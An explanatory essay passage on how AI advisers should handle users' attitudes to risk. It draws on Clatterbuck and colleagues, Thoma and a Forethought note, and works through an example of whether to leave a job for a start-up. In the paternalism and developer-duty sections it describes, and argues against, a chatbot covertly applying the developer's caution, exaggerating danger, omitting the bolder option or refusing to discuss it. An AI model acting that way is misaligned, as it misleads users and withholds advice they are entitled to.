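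A proxy needs good information about the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that choices between hypothetical lotteries provide it, because the results change with the stakes and the method. They prefer general questions about willingness to take risks, citing a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which such answers were fairly reliable. They also recommend looking at what people have done, such as how early they usually arrive at the airport. A system could ask again after a bad result, for example by telling the user that the result had a 20% chance of happening and asking whether she still wants decisions of that kind.

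Answers to general questions can also be unstable, since many Americans changed their answer about financial risk within two years. The researchers suggest sorting users into a few broad groups and then refining the estimate, which is sensible provided the chatbot treats the first answer as a rough guide. In a conversation about the start-up, asking whether the user could live on £20,000 for a year would be more informative than asking how adventurous she is.

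### What developers owe their users

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe their users a moral duty of care as well as any legal one. A driver who knows his brakes are faulty is reckless, and one who never has them checked is negligent. By analogy, a developer should test how its system behaves under different attitudes to risk, publish the results, and refuse to offer plainly dangerous settings, such as one that makes a financial assistant put everything into lottery tickets.

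The researchers add that developers have reputations to protect. Users trust a product when it is competent, responds to their reliance on it, and gives evidence of both. An adviser that is far bolder or far more timid than its user may lose her trust even if its recommendations turn out well.

More controversially, they think it highly plausible that a well-designed system should respect the developer's attitude to risk as well as the user's, because the developer shares responsibility for what the system does. The philosopher Luc Bovens makes a similar case for human decision-makers. In Thoma's account of his argument, a person may reasonably choose more cautiously for others than for herself, because she cannot accept a terrible outcome happening while she is in charge.

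Thoma replies that if the choice is really up to decision-makers, it is unclear why they may be more cautious but not bolder. The argument is even weaker for advice. A developer may refuse to offer a service it considers too dangerous, just as a financial planner may turn away a client who wants to put all his savings into cryptocurrency. But a user who asks what would be best for her has no reason to want the answer to reflect the developer's fear of bad publicity, especially if nobody tells her that it does.

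Leaving the final decision to the user doesn't fulfill the duty of care. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although Uber had disabled an automatic braking system and the car alerted her just 0.2 seconds before the impact. The researchers warn that developers may try to avoid liability by asking users to approve a system's plans at the last second. A chatbot does something similar when it gives a one-sided answer and then reminds the user that the decision is hers, because she is responsible for a choice she lacked the information to make.

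### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Thoma notes that a fixed risk setting is paternalistic only if the decision was the user's to make. Whether to change jobs is clearly the user's decision. Thoma also cites the ideal of liberal neutrality, under which governments and powerful companies should not impose one view on a matter where reasonable people disagree. If reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, both arguments favour letting users choose their own risk settings.

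Honest advice against a gamble is not paternalistic in this sense, because the user can ignore it. A chatbot interferes when it tries to make her play safe by exaggerating the danger, leaving out the bolder option, or refusing to discuss it.

It is less clear whether good advice must follow the user's attitude to risk. In Thoma's medical example, one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18, an average loss of 1.8 years. Suppose the patient would have chosen the first, but her doctor chooses the second and she loses no years. If she was cautious only as a way to live longer, she got everything she wanted. If she also wanted to avoid the risk itself, the doctor's choice deprived her of that, even though it didn't shorten her life.

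Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. Thoma is less sure that this follows if risk attitudes are only strategies. A cautious person might be glad to have someone bolder act for her, as some investors hire a manager because they know they would panic.

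Caution can also defeat the user's own aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a saver who chooses the safest investment every time and is then almost certain to retire with far less money. She may be cautious about each decision and also about being poor in old age, and then no adviser can defer to both attitudes. A good adviser would point out the conflict and ask which matters more to her, because it would be paternalistic to correct her without saying so, and following her choices without comment would leave her with a result she fears.

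### Vulnerable users and other people

According to Thoma, the philosopher Jonker holds that protecting vulnerable people requires extra caution when nobody knows their attitude to risk. By contrast, Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that choosing a riskier option for someone else is sometimes permissible, and is easier to justify when everyone involved is vulnerable and has only bad options.

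Two vulnerable users can need opposite advice about risk. Suppose one will lose her home unless she finds £10,000 by Friday, and she can have either £6,000 for certain or a 40% chance of £10,000. The gamble is worth only £4,000 on average, but it is her only chance of keeping her home. The other user already has the £10,000 he needs, so gambling with it could only put his home at risk.

A developer therefore cannot protect vulnerable users by making its model more cautious with all of them. The developer should have the model find out which loss would be disastrous for each user and whether there are other ways to avoid it, such as a repayment plan. People chasing gambling losses also tend to believe that one more bet is their only hope, so the model should check whether that is true before basing advice on it.

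The case for deference is weakest when other people bear the risk. A self-driving car that copied the attitude of a passenger who hates being late might drive 30 mph over the speed limit. The passenger can accept that danger for himself but not for pedestrians. The same issue arises when a parent asks for advice on investing money set aside for a child, or when someone with epilepsy asks about driving while she reduces her medication. An adviser can follow the user's attitude to her own losses and still give full weight to the losses of others.

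Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry about indirect effects. If many bold systems enter a market, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to keep up, much as careful drivers speed up in fast traffic. Bold advice to millions of people could have the same effect.

### Questioning the choice itself

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, an exploratory note from April 2026, proposes that an adviser should often question the options, which the positions so far take as given. Its draft instructions describe the model as a "thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The model should ask about the user's situation when it needs to, point out when a decision is unusually important, and look for alternatives when someone presents only two options. If it has enough context and the user wants a recommendation, it should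 give one.

The author compared hoped-for answers with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four invented scenarios. In high-stakes cases, the chatbots often went straight into a detailed analysis even when they lacked the information to do it well. In one scenario, a restless product manager at the bank Monzo is considering starting a company. The hoped-for answer mentions part-time consulting and joining a young company as less risky alternatives, and asks what is behind the restlessness.

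The note is tentative, and its author spent only a couple of days on it. The author acknowledges that questions can annoy users. Questions can also delay a decision until the opportunity has gone, which would favour the status quo. But looking for alternatives sometimes removes the disagreement about risk.

Suppose the woman considering the start-up arranges freelance work to fall back on, so that failure would leave her with £30,000 instead of £20,000. The table shows the chance of success she would then need.

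| Her attitude to risk | If failure means £20,000 | If failure means £30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 33% | 20% |
| r of 1 | 50% | 29% |
| r of 2 | 67% | 40% |

At even odds, these three people would disagree about the original choice, but the new option suits them all. An adviser helps the user more by finding such an option than by picking exactly the right degree of risk aversion.

### What each position would say about the start-up

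If no such option exists, the model must advise on the original choice, and the positions lead to different replies.

| Position | Advice at even odds |
|---|---|
| Risk neutrality across all users, counting income | Leave, because the average rises by £10,000 |
| Risk neutrality across all users, counting well-being | No preference if users typically have an r of 1 |
| Buchak's default for a user whose attitude is unknown | Stay, if it is reasonable to demand a 67% chance |
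| Deference to a user whose attitude is known | Leave if she would accept 41%, stay if she needs 67% |
| A tool with a declared setting | Give that setting's recommendation, and say how cautious the setting is |
| Extra protection for vulnerable users | Stay if an income of £20,000 would cost her her home |
| Forethought's draft instructions | Ask about her reasons, finances and other options, then recommend |

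A single reply could satisfy most of them. The model could say that the move is worth making if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of success, or about 67% if halving her income would hurt her badly, and then ask which case applies to her. She would see how the recommendation depends on her attitude to risk, and could correct the model's estimate of the odds.

Some users will want advice without answering questions first, so the model will have to rely on the developer's default attitude to risk. A default based on the average user would suit more people, while Buchak's default would protect the most cautious users from risks they don't want. Either way, the developer should have the model state the attitude it assumes in a sentence, so that users with a different attitude know to discount the advice.
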